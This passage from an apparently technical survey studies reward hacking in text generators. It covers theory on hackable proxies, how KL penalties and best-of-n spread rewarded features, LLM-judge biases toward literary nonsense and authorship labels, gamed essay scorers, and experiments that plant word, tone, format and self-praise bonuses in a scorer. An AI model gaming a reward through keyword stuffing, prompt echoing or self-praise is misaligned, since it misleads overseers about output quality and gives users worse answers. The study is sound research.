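so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and lowers the quality. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and optimisation within the set can never trade quality for score.

Their main theorem implies that almost no pairs of rewards are unhackable. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is much stricter than ranking every text correctly. Suppose the true values of the umbrella haiku, an ordinary haiku and the tears haiku are 10, 5 and 0, and a proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 10, 9 and 0. A generator that always writes the ordinary haiku has an average quality of 5 and an average score of 9, while one that writes the umbrella haiku 60% of the time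 and the tears haiku 40% of the time averages 6 on both. Moving from the second generator to the first raises the score by three points and lowers the quality by one.

Leaving something out of the proxy is sometimes safe if policies don't randomise. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts two of them is unhackable, but a proxy that counts only one, the attic, is hackable because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. Similarly, if form, rain and melancholy matter equally in a haiku, a scorer that checks only the syllables is hackable because nonsense in 5-7-5 scores higher than a sad poem about rain with one syllable too many.

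The theorem carries over to text fairly well. Skalse and colleagues study finite decision processes, and writing up to a maximum length is one, with the words so far as the state and the next token as the action. However, a real generator has a fixed number of weights and can't produce every possible distribution, so training may reach a smaller set of policies than the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues also prove that finite sets of policies always have some unhackable proxies that don't simply copy the true ranking. Choosing between several saved versions of a generator involves such a finite set, but the proof doesn't establish whether a particular scorer is one of those proxies.

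The definition gives little indication of how much damage to expect. A proxy counts as hackable whether the loss of quality is tiny or total, and even if the loss appears only between policies that no training run would ever visit. In the three-haiku example, fully optimising the flawed proxy produces the umbrella haiku every time, which is the best possible result. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A crude word list and a carefully trained reward model are both hackable, so a designer can't use the definition to choose between them.

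### How far a bonus spreads a feature

A more useful calculation for designers starts from the KL-penalised objective, the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original generator. Write $p_0$ for that generator's distribution over texts for one request, and define a new distribution, with $Z$ as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}$$

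Solving this for $\tilde r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=p^*$, so $p^*$ maximizes the objective. This matches the multiplication by $\exp(\lambda\tilde r)$ from above, with $\lambda=1/\beta$.

Suppose a feature, such as the word "sorrow", adds a bonus $b$ to the score, and the rest of the score is unrelated to it. The bonus multiplies the odds that a text has the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$. If the original generator uses the word in 1% of its poems, the odds are 1 to 99. With $b/\beta=5$, the factor is about 148, so the odds become 1.5 to 1 and the word appears in 60% of poems. If $\beta$ is 0.1, this requires a bonus of half a point.

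Best-of-$n$ follows a different rule. If having the feature decides the ranking, it wins whenever at least one of the $n$ candidates contains it. For a feature with base rate $q$, the probability of that is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1% and $n$ at 100, this is 63%. It can never exceed $nq$, so selection multiplies a feature's frequency by at most $n$, while the factor under a KL penalty grows exponentially with the bonus. The table shows both for three base rates.

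| Share of texts with the feature at first | KL penalty, $b/\beta=5$ | KL penalty, $b/\beta=10$ | Best of 16 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | over 99% | 56% | 99% |
| 1% | 60% | over 99% | 15% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% | 0.2% | 1% |

The first and last rows suggest why optimisation so often produces tricks with words. Even a scorer that recognises good writing might give a mood word the same bonus as a detail as telling as the dry coat. If the original generator uses the mood word in 5% of poems and such a detail in one poem in ten thousand, optimisation with $b/\beta=5$ raises these rates to 89% and 1.5%. The generator now uses both more often, but a reader would mostly notice the mood words.

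Wang and colleagues propose something similar in words. They call traits such as verbosity "survivor features" because these still affect the score after a scorer has reduced many considerations to one number. They argue that optimisation selects for these traits because they are easier to produce than real improvement. This is part of their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a framework for organising findings, not a proven result. The calculation defines more precisely what makes a trait easy to produce, at least for the penalised optimum, which is that the original generator already produces it often.

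In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score depended only on how far the generator had moved from the original, and adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The formula for $p^*$ describes an ideal endpoint that a training run may never reach.

### Which flaw invites which pattern

*Uncapped counts* reward repetition. Suppose each additional "tears" makes a poem ten times less likely under the original generator, and the scorer adds $b$ for every use. At the penalised optimum, each additional use then multiplies a poem's probability by $0.1\,e^{b/\beta}$. With $b/\beta=2$ that factor is 0.74, and a generator limited to seventeen uses averages just under three. With $b/\beta=3$ the factor is 2.0, and the average is about sixteen. The factor passes 1 at about $b/\beta=2.3$, so a small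 change in the penalty near that point can turn a slightly repetitive generator into one that writes little else. Real generators may switch sooner because, as Holtzman and colleagues found, each repetition tends to make the next one more probable. If the scorer rewards only the first use, a poem with two uses is ten times less likely than a poem with one, as it was before training.

Rewarding *similarity to the prompt* encourages echoing, because a copy of the prompt has the highest possible cosine similarity. A copy also maximizes rewards for overlapping words. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) trained a generator to rewrite sentences in another style, such as turning a negative review into a positive one. Their content reward compares each word, and the runs of two or three words around it, with the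 nearby part of the original sentence. It adds a point for a match and subtracts one for a mismatch, so a verbatim copy gets the highest score. The words with the most attention from a style classifier are exempt, and their reward increases with the classifier's confidence in the target style.

The best strategy under this reward is to copy the sentence and swap the words that carry the style, which is what the user wants in this task. One output turned a complaint about people taking advantage of the writer's youth into praise for how well they take care of the writer, and kept the ending word for word. On restaurant and other business reviews, human raters judged 60% of the outputs successful on style, content and fluency together, up from 36% before reinforcement learning. Upadhyay and colleagues also report less repetition than in earlier systems, based on their own reading of the outputs.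 But if the user asked for a poem, the same content reward would encourage the generator to repeat the request.

Classifiers that rely on single words reward keyword stuffing. In the simplest kind, each word adds a fixed weight to the log-odds of "sad". If "sorrow" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a poem that starts at 50%, the probability rises to 82%. A second sad word of the same weight raises it to 95%, and a third to 99%. Each word raises the probability by less, so a KL penalty should eventually stop the stuffing. But GRPO in its original form divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies small gaps, so the push towards more sad words can continue even when every poem in the group scores between 98% and 99%.

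A scorer can also encourage stuffing by penalizing wrong guesses too lightly, as happened with *AffectGPT-RL*. Its model takes a video and lists the emotions of the person in it. The metric groups synonyms, merges related emotions using a chart called an emotion wheel, and compares the answer's groups with those in the human labels. It then computes F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the answer's groups that are right. The reward is the average F1 over five wheels.

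If the labels fall into two groups on one wheel, joy and fear, the answer "happy" has perfect precision and a recall of one half, so its F1 is 0.67. Adding "joyful" and "cheerful" changes nothing, because they belong to a group the answer already covers. Adding "afraid" raises the score to 1, while adding "angry" instead lowers it to 0.5. A right guess gains twice as much as a wrong one loses, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one in three.

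To stop the long lists of emotion words, the researchers multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as the list grows longer than the labels. All three versions of this penalty worked, and they lowered the test score by less than a point, from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The test used the same kind of metric as the training, so the score without a penalty looked like the best result. These figures come from emotion recognition and may not carry over to creative writing, since a poem has no labelled emotions to compare with.

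### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of quality under growing optimisation come from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments with a gold reward model. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-c\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-c\log d)$$

where $a$ and $c$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The gold score rises at first, peaks (at $d=a/2c$ for best-of-$n$) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The researchers attribute losses from independent noise to a smaller $a$, and the eventual fall mostly to $c$, which captures the extremal kind of failure. Larger reward models had a smaller $c$, and more preference data also led to less overoptimisation. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, which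 makes it a real prediction and not only a good fit.

The generators were GPT-3 models following general instructions, and no people judged poems in the experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. It also finds that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, rely more heavily on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. These results give reason to doubt that a tight KL limit alone would prevent surface tricks in creative writing.

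*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data. In its model, where true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain in quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't improve the guarantee, and the generator may exploit the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. Ignoring $p$ and the constants, doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

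The paper tests the data part of this law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy models, the square root of the logarithm explains 99% of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line explains 57%. A plain logarithm fits those models about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The experiment doesn't use human preferences or train a generator.

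Besides rising and then falling, quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, according to an analysis of selection methods that Wahi cites. The covariance formula allows for all of these because the covariance can change sign from one stage to the next. In some cases quality hardly changes. Wahi reports that changing a prompt to use a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This is close to keyword stuffing, and a researcher who waited for quality to fall would have missed it.

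### Which flaw a generator will find

None of these results can be used to predict which flaw a particular generator will exploit. The formula for $p^*$ shows where training would end if it ran to completion, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce texts that the generator happens to write. Wahi similarly distinguishes what a method can represent from what an optimiser finds. In a run of 6,400 stories, like the one by Rajendhran and colleagues, a trick with a base rate of 1% would appear about 64 times even if training never made it more common. At a base rate of one in a million, it would probably never appear, however large its bonus.

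Whether a generator learns a trick also depends on whether the score rises along the way. If a scorer adds points for each mood word, the generator can drift in small steps towards a poem full of them. It may never get there if the scorer instead gives a large bonus only to poems with ten mood words, because adding one or two earns nothing. One trick can also crowd out another, which the calculations above ignore because they treat each feature separately. A haiku has only seventeen syllables, so one filled with the word "tears" has no room for the words of the request.

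Theory can't predict how many training steps a flaw takes to appear, but researchers have measured this by deliberately planting biases in scorers. A designer can estimate $q$ in advance by sampling from the untrained generator, and $b$ with the removal test. Together with $\beta$, these estimates give a rough ranking of the known flaws by how far each would spread, but they can't reveal flaws the designer hasn't thought of.

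## Tests of scorers without training a generator

Without training a model, a researcher can measure how much a scorer over-rewards a feature. The usual method is to prepare texts that have the feature to different degrees and compare the scores they receive. Researchers have tested counting formulas, exam-scoring software and, more recently, LLM judges this way.

### Literary nonsense

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story published in The Star in March 2026, describes a test of OpenAI's models by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He started with a plain passage: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out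 of 10. The most extreme versions were almost total nonsense. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and the models rated it highly.

Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. He says they consistently rated nonsense higher, even with their "reasoning" features switched on. The research had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported it, and the AFP story gives neither average scores nor the number of trials, so the size of the effect is unclear.

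Some of those ratings may have been reasonable. The plain passage has almost no literary merit, and a reader who gave it 2 out of 10 could fairly give the nonsense a 3 for effort. A harder test would check whether the nonsense also outscores a passage that is both plain and good, like the haiku about the dry coat.

The extreme versions add impressive words but also lose the story and most of the grammar, so it is unclear which change affects the scores. A useful control would be an equally odd sentence made of unliterary words, such as "Grandmother's invoice sneezed through laminated cheese." If the models rated it as highly as the line about the eschaton, they would be rewarding strangeness. A much lower rating would mean that they were rewarding vocabulary, and the trick would be keyword stuffing with "literary" as the requested tone.

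Heilig also added nonsense to arguments that he asked the models to evaluate, and the nonsense could shift their responses in either direction. This effect is harder to explain as lenient scoring of experimental prose.

He had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and afterwards he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. His post may also have ended up in the training data, or the newer models may just describe odd prose this way. Either of the first two explanations would make the published phrases useless for testing later models, so it would be safer to use new ones when repeating the experiment.

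Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP that he wasn't sure human beings are so different. Obscure prose does impress plenty of people. But a training run may use the same judge for thousands of stories, so its weakness biases the scores in the same direction every time, while the quirks of thousands of different readers would partly cancel out. Shevlin worries about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

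An older scorer had a similar weakness, which was visible in its formula. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) describes automatic scoring for a test of creative thinking about a door. The scores depended more on the number of answers and the length of the sentences, measured in prepositional phrases, than on originality, and the scorer could not evaluate whether an answer was appropriate. Long nonsense could therefore beat the human participants. The program that generated the nonsense took random nouns, verbs and adjectives from a network of concepts related to doors to make the answers seem meaningful. GPT-5 has no scoring formula to inspect, so Heilig had to find the weakness by trying different words.

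### Labels attached to a text

A judge's response can also depend on what it is told about a text. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) tested this in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, using three Italian children's stories that ChatGPT had written in the style of Roald Dahl. They gave each story to four language models, changing only the label that identified its author as a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Each model filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every combination of story and label, 3,600 questionnaires in total.

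The models gave lower ratings to stories labeled as AI-written. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for "beautiful" was 5.34 with the human label and 4.92 with the AI label. The difference was larger when the models rated whether the story could win a literary prize, where the average fell from 3.09 to 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. Stories with the joint label were in between, at 5.25 for "beautiful" and 2.71 for the literary prize.

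The prize question exaggerates the bias. Many people who award literary prizes would not give one to an AI, so a judge can reasonably lower its estimate without rating the story itself any lower. The rating for beauty is better evidence because the author has no obvious bearing on it. The size of the drop also varied widely between the four models. More than half of the average gap on the prize question comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose rating fell from 3.73 to 2.08, while Llama 3.1's fell only from 2.50 to 2.18. The 3,600 questionnaires are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from repeated runs of four models on three stories, and Rospocher and colleagues acknowledge that these runs are not fully independent.

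*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar bias in judgments of literary style, which is stronger in AI judges than in people. It also finds that the same features of a text can count for or against it depending on the stated author.

The Italian study's yes-or-no questions are especially relevant to rubric design. The models also answered whether the stories contained violence or discrimination based on physical appearance, and the label made no substantial difference to these answers. They reported such discrimination in 65.0% of questionnaires with the human label and 62.0% with the AI label. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that questions like these are more objective and leave less room for the label to influence the answers.

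However, a judge that gives stable answers can still be wrong. For the same three stories, Gemini reported such discrimination every time under the human label, while GPT-4o mini reported it in 1.7% of cases. The researchers had prompted ChatGPT to put more than one form of discrimination into each story, and the one they quote from is about a prince so round that his neck disappears in his folds, so GPT-4o mini probably missed discrimination that was there. Replacing "is it beautiful?" with a checklist would make the answers depend less on the label, but a designer would still have to check them against the text.

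The experiment doesn't test whether a generator could raise its score by writing "a melancholic haiku" above its poem. The experimenters put the label in their instructions and repeated it in the questionnaire, so a model had no reason to doubt it. A judge might discount a label inside a poem because the generator wrote it. The experiment's labels also named an author, which nobody can check by reading the story, whereas a judge can read a haiku and decide whether it is melancholic.

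An LLM judge receives the instructions and the poem as one sequence of tokens and has to work out which parts are evidence about quality. A direct test would give the judge the same melancholic haiku without a title and with the titles "A Melancholic Haiku", "A Joyful Haiku" and "Tuesday". If the judge rates the poem as more melancholic with the correct label than with "Tuesday", the label itself raises the score. The "A Joyful Haiku" version would show whether the judge checks the title against the poem, and the untitled version would show whether having any title makes a poem look more finished.

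### Experts, ordinary readers and LLM judges

Because the label experiments hold the text fixed, they don't show which texts a judge prefers when it isn't told who wrote them. In their 2025 conference paper *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas compared three kinds of judge on the same task. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of at most five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions ruled out the obvious plot, which for these words is stamping a letter and sending it. After removing outliers, they had 431 stories.

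The experts were two psychology graduate students with experience in creative writing, and they rated every story without being told who wrote it. Ninety-six non-experts, recruited online, rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. The LLM judges were versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. The table gives the average creativity ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Its last two columns give regression coefficients, which measure how strongly a feature predicts a judge's rating when the other features are held constant.

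| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by language models | Number of unique words | Distance from other stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 0.42 | −0.58 |

The experts preferred the human stories by more than a point, and the other two groups preferred the AI stories by a similar or larger margin. The number of unique words was the best positive predictor of LLM judges' ratings and had almost no relationship with experts' ratings. "Distance from other stories" is the average difference in meaning between a story and the others written from the same three words. Experts tended to rate stories higher when this distance was greater, while LLM judges tended to rate them lower.

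If LLM judges do reward a larger vocabulary, a generator could raise its score by adding new words but not by repeating old ones. The haiku made only of "tears" has one unique word, so the repetition would gain it nothing. Describing the letter in a story as yellowed, brittle, lavender-scented and forgotten would add four unique words, which could raise the score even if the plot didn't need them.

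The regression can't establish that unique words themselves earn points, however, because it has no term for who wrote a story. Language models wrote longer stories with more unusual vocabulary, and their stories also resembled each other more. The number of unique words may therefore partly stand in for everything else that LLM judges liked about AI stories. To find out, someone would have to reverse the removal test by adding adjectives to a human story and having the judges score it again.

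The results also suggest that a rubric with several criteria can be less informative than it appears. The judges rated originality, surprise and effectiveness as well as creativity. For the LLM judges, the correlations between these four ratings were between 0.92 and 0.99, so adding up all four would give nearly the same ranking as using just one. For non-experts, the correlations were between 0.64 and 0.74. The three LLM judges also agreed closely with each other, but a shared bias could produce the same agreement.

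The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human ones. This repetition is almost impossible to notice when reading a single story, and a judge that grades each story separately cannot penalise it. The LLM judges gave lower scores to stories that stood apart, so they would, if anything, reward it.

The experts were not necessarily right. There were only two of them, and although they weren't told who wrote each story, they correctly identified the author as a human or an AI 94% of the time. Some of their preference for human stories may therefore be the same bias that Rospocher and colleagues found in language models. The LLM judges identified the author correctly 71% of the time but still preferred the AI stories.

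Ordinary readers may agree with the LLM judges about longer stories too. *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*, a column in the newspaper Politis, describes an experiment in which Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave 1,682 Americans one of six stories of about 1,000 words each. Published human writers wrote three of them, and GPT-4 wrote the other three on the same themes. Readers rated GPT-4's stories as better and more absorbing. They also gave higher ratings to stories they were told a human had written, although that was true only half the time. Three pairs of stories are too few to support a claim about fiction in general.

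Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber*, which appears to cover the same research, says the psychologists suggest that readers like AI texts because they are usually clearer and less complex than human literature. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that AI stories had more complex sentences than human ones. Both could be true, because a story can have long sentences full of rare adjectives and still leave nothing to interpret. Ismayilzada and colleagues also compared AI with amateurs writing five-sentence stories, while the other research compared it with published authors.

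Whether the LLM judges were wrong therefore depends on who asked for the story. The judges' preference for AI stories mostly matched that of the 96 non-experts, so a generator that satisfied it would not be gaming the score if a non-expert had made the request. It would be gaming the score if an editor had wanted something unlike the other submissions, because the judges marked such stories down.

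### Copied sentences and meaningless essays

Both tricks are older than LLM judges. In text style transfer, the sentence-rewriting task that Upadhyay and colleagues worked on, researchers usually measured style with a classifier, meaning with a similarity score and fluency with a third measure. If the target style is Shakespeare's, a program that copies its input gets a perfect score for meaning but fails on style. A program that ignores the input and returns any sentence by Shakespeare does well on style but fails on meaning.

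In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020), Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer surveyed 23 papers in this field and concluded that the usual metrics were easy to game. A major problem was that researchers averaged each measure over all the sentences before combining the averages. Suppose a program copies half of its inputs and answers the other half with random lines of Shakespeare. It averages 0.5 for style, about 0.5 for meaning and 1 for fluency. The geometric mean of these is

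$$\sqrt[3]{0.5\times0.5\times1}\approx0.63$$

which beats an honest program that gets 0.6 on all three measures for every sentence. Yet the first program never once does what the user asked.

Krishna and colleagues recommend combining the measures for each sentence before averaging. Multiplying the three scores gives every output of the cheating program about zero, because each copy fails on style and each random line fails on meaning. The honest program gets 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22.

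Multiplying the scores is less effective against keyword stuffing. If the input is "I left my umbrella on the train", the output "Forsooth, I left my umbrella on the train" is fluent and keeps nearly all of the meaning. A classifier that has learned to associate "forsooth" with Shakespeare may well accept the style too. All three scores would then be high for the same sentence, so it makes no difference whether the designer multiplies before averaging or after. The designer needs a better classifier or a human judge who knows Shakespeare's style.

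Exam software had the same problems earlier. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to trick e-rater, a program that scored essays for the company behind the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. They told the experts how the program worked and compared its scores with those of two trained human readers. The experts found it easier to get scores that were too high than too low. One wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and e-rater gave the essay its top score.

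Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built the BABEL Generator with a group of students in 2014. The program takes up to three keywords and writes a grammatical but meaningless essay around them, full of rare words. Perelman reported that commercial scoring software, including e-rater, gave its essays high scores. These essays combine prompt echoing with keyword stuffing, since the keywords come from the exam question and most of the other words are there to sound educated.

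The exam company's researchers responded by building a detector for BABEL essays, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described in 2018. A detector like this blocks one source of rare words, but the scorer still rewards them. Scorers have changed more since language models replaced the older formulas. Walsh and Ivan's experiment with duplicated answers suggests that crude repetition is probably much less effective against a recent LLM judge than it was against e-rater.

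Meaningless prose in an elevated vocabulary has kept working for longer. BABEL essays and Heilig's sentence about the eschaton, more than a decade apart, both scored well by combining impressive words with no meaning. The older program counted features such as word length, so it could not have detected that the essay was meaningless. GPT-5.4 can presumably explain why Heilig's sentence is nonsense if asked, so the high rating it gave is harder to account for.

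### From a flaw to a habit

Every text in these tests came from someone looking for a weakness or from a writer who knew nothing about the scorer. A generator in training differs from both, because it finds a flaw only if it already writes something close enough to be rewarded.

If the untrained generator would write something like Heilig's extreme sentence once in a billion stories, even a bonus of ten times the KL coefficient would raise its frequency at the penalised optimum only to about one in 45,000. The sentence would probably never appear in a run of a few thousand stories. But if 5% of stories already have one more adjective than they need, a bonus of three times the coefficient would raise that share to 51%.

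Heilig's versions became gradually more far-fetched, from the adjective to the eschaton, so a generator could drift towards the extreme sentence if each step raised the rating a little. Published average ratings for each step would show whether this happened, but only for one short passage, not for the stories that a particular generator writes.

A generator can still learn to game a scorer that passes these tests. Heilig tried a few categories of words, and Powers and colleagues relied on their experts' ingenuity. Reinforcement learning tries thousands of texts and reinforces whatever scores well, including features that no tester would have thought to check, such as the word "galactic" in the stories by Baldo and colleagues.

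## Training experiments with a flaw planted in the scorer

Finding out which flaws a generator will exploit requires training it, but ordinary training runs are hard to interpret because a scorer usually has many flaws and nobody knows the true quality of each text. Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by planting a known flaw. Suppose a judge gives each haiku a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher adds half a point whenever the haiku contains the word "Tuesday". The researcher trains the generator on the total but records the judge's score and the bonus separately. If the total rises while the judge's score stays flat or falls, the generator is gaining points by using "Tuesday" more often.

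### A bonus on top of a judge's score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment for such experiments and named it CHERRL. (They are a different team from Wang, Tian and colleagues, who wrote the survey on reward hacking.) CHERRL uses the split into quality and bias, with an LLM judge's score standing in for quality:

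$$S_{\text{proxy}}=S_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

One judge grades the answer against a rubric and returns the clean score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if it finds the planted feature and 0 otherwise. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the team trained the generator, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO.

The experiments used two datasets: VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Each run planted one of four bonuses in the scorer, and all four were used on both datasets. The word bonus rewarded "empower" and related words on VerInstruct and closings like "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. The tone bonus rewarded blessing phrases, and the self-praise bonus rewarded statements such as a claim that the answer meets the user's needs. The format bonus rewarded a fixed layout, which on VerInstruct had three parts.

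The generator gamed the score in six of the eight settings. Because gaming develops gradually, the team dated its *onset* using two measures. The first was the average gap between the two scores, which is half the share of answers that earned the bonus. The second was how common the feature was among answers with a proxy score of at least 0.99. The onset is the first training step at which both measures, averaged over five neighbouring steps, exceed their thresholds. The team tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The gap thresholds corresponded to between 16% and 24% of answers earning the bonus.

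| Dataset | Bonus | Onset (training step) | Range over the twelve threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No gaming | | |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
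| HealthBench | Format | No gaming | | |

### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues distinguish how soon a generator finds a flaw (*discoverability*) from how quickly it makes more use of the flaw afterwards (*exploitability*). They explain discoverability with the odds ratio in the table, which measures whether the feature tends to appear in good answers. Call an answer good if its clean score is above 0.5 and bad otherwise. If $g_1$ good answers have the feature and $g_0$ lack it, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the same counts for bad answers, then

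$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{g_1/g_0}{h_1/h_0}$$

If 30 of 100 good answers contain "empower" and 20 of 100 bad ones do, the odds are 3 to 7 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. The team calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps, before any gaming began.

The explanation makes sense under GRPO. If good answers tend to contain "empower", training on the clean score alone already makes the word more common. Self-praise had a ratio of about a half on both datasets, so it tended to appear in worse answers. A self-praising answer still scores higher overall if its clean score is less than half a point lower, but its advantage is smaller, so the generator should take longer to learn to produce self-praise.

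The evidence for this is fairly thin. Within each dataset, a lower ratio went with a later onset, but three runs would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the runs in both datasets would do so one time in 36. The team also varied the size of the bonus for two of the settings and reports that the relationship held. Yet with a bonus of 0.3, the format setting on VerInstruct had both the higher ratio (0.88, against 0.79 for words on HealthBench) and the later onset (step 316, against 133). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. These two settings come from different datasets, which may explain the reversal, but in that case something besides the odds ratio also affects the onset.

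The ratio also leaves out how common the feature is. The team suggests that gaming did not appear in two settings because the feature was rare, since few people bless the reader while following an instruction.

The main finding on exploitability is that the model picked up the rewarded words much faster than the rewarded format. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 hardly changed this. The team attributes the difference to the format being harder to produce. When they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time, the tone 98.67% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. Only one run had a slow climb, so other explanations are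 possible. For example, some of VerInstruct's instructions may require a layout that conflicts with the rewarded one.

Word bonuses are easy to exploit partly because the generator can already write any word. A word also takes up little space, so the generator can add one to almost any answer without making the rest much worse. A three-part structure, by contrast, affects the whole answer, probably even when the answer is a haiku.

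The VerInstruct word run also seems to have produced repetition. Several of the AI agents that later examined the training logs described the pattern as stuffing, spam or repetition of "empower", even though the bonus was all-or-nothing and one use should have been enough. If they were right, one possible reason is that GRPO reinforces every token in a high-scoring answer equally, including repeats of the word that earned nothing extra. Another is that the judge checking for the feature was a language model, which may have recognised it more reliably when the word appeared more often.

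### Scores on benchmarks

The team then tested the trained generators on benchmarks from their own domains and on general ones. IFBench measures instruction following, WritingBench covers many kinds of writing, and HealthBench is a medical benchmark that also supplied one of the training datasets. The fairest comparison for each run with a planted bonus is the run without one, because ordinary training also changes the scores.

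| Bonus in training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | WritingBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench | WritingBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 4.5 | 42.8 | 4.5 |
| None | 33.3 | 4.4 | 47.4 | 4.1 |
| Words | 27.3 | 3.9 | 44.4 | 4.0 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 3.9 | 36.1 | 3.3 |
| Format | 27.3 | 4.0 | | |
| Tone | | | 43.2 | 4.0 |

Every generator that gamed its score did worse in its own domain than the one trained without a bonus. Self-praise hurt performance the most, and on both datasets it left the generator worse than before training.

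The WritingBench scores are more relevant to creative writing but harder to interpret. After training on VerInstruct, the three planted bonuses each lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.5 points compared with training without a bonus. After training on HealthBench, the score fell from 4.5 to 4.1 even without a bonus. The word and tone bonuses lowered it by only another 0.1, and only the self-praise bonus made a large difference. Comparing the word run with the untrained model would therefore overstate the bonus's effect, because training on medical questions accounts for most of the half-point fall.

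On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares answers, some of the generators that gamed the scorer did no worse than those trained without a bonus. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising generator scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. The team suspects that the benchmark's evaluator also rewards some of the features that earned the bonus.

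The clean score has a similar weakness, because it comes from an LLM judge with biases of its own. Two of the authors graded answers sampled from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Such errors make it harder to be sure that quality fell when the clean score drops by a few hundredths. They don't affect the gap between the two scores, because the clean score cancels out of the subtraction.

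### Dating the onset from training logs

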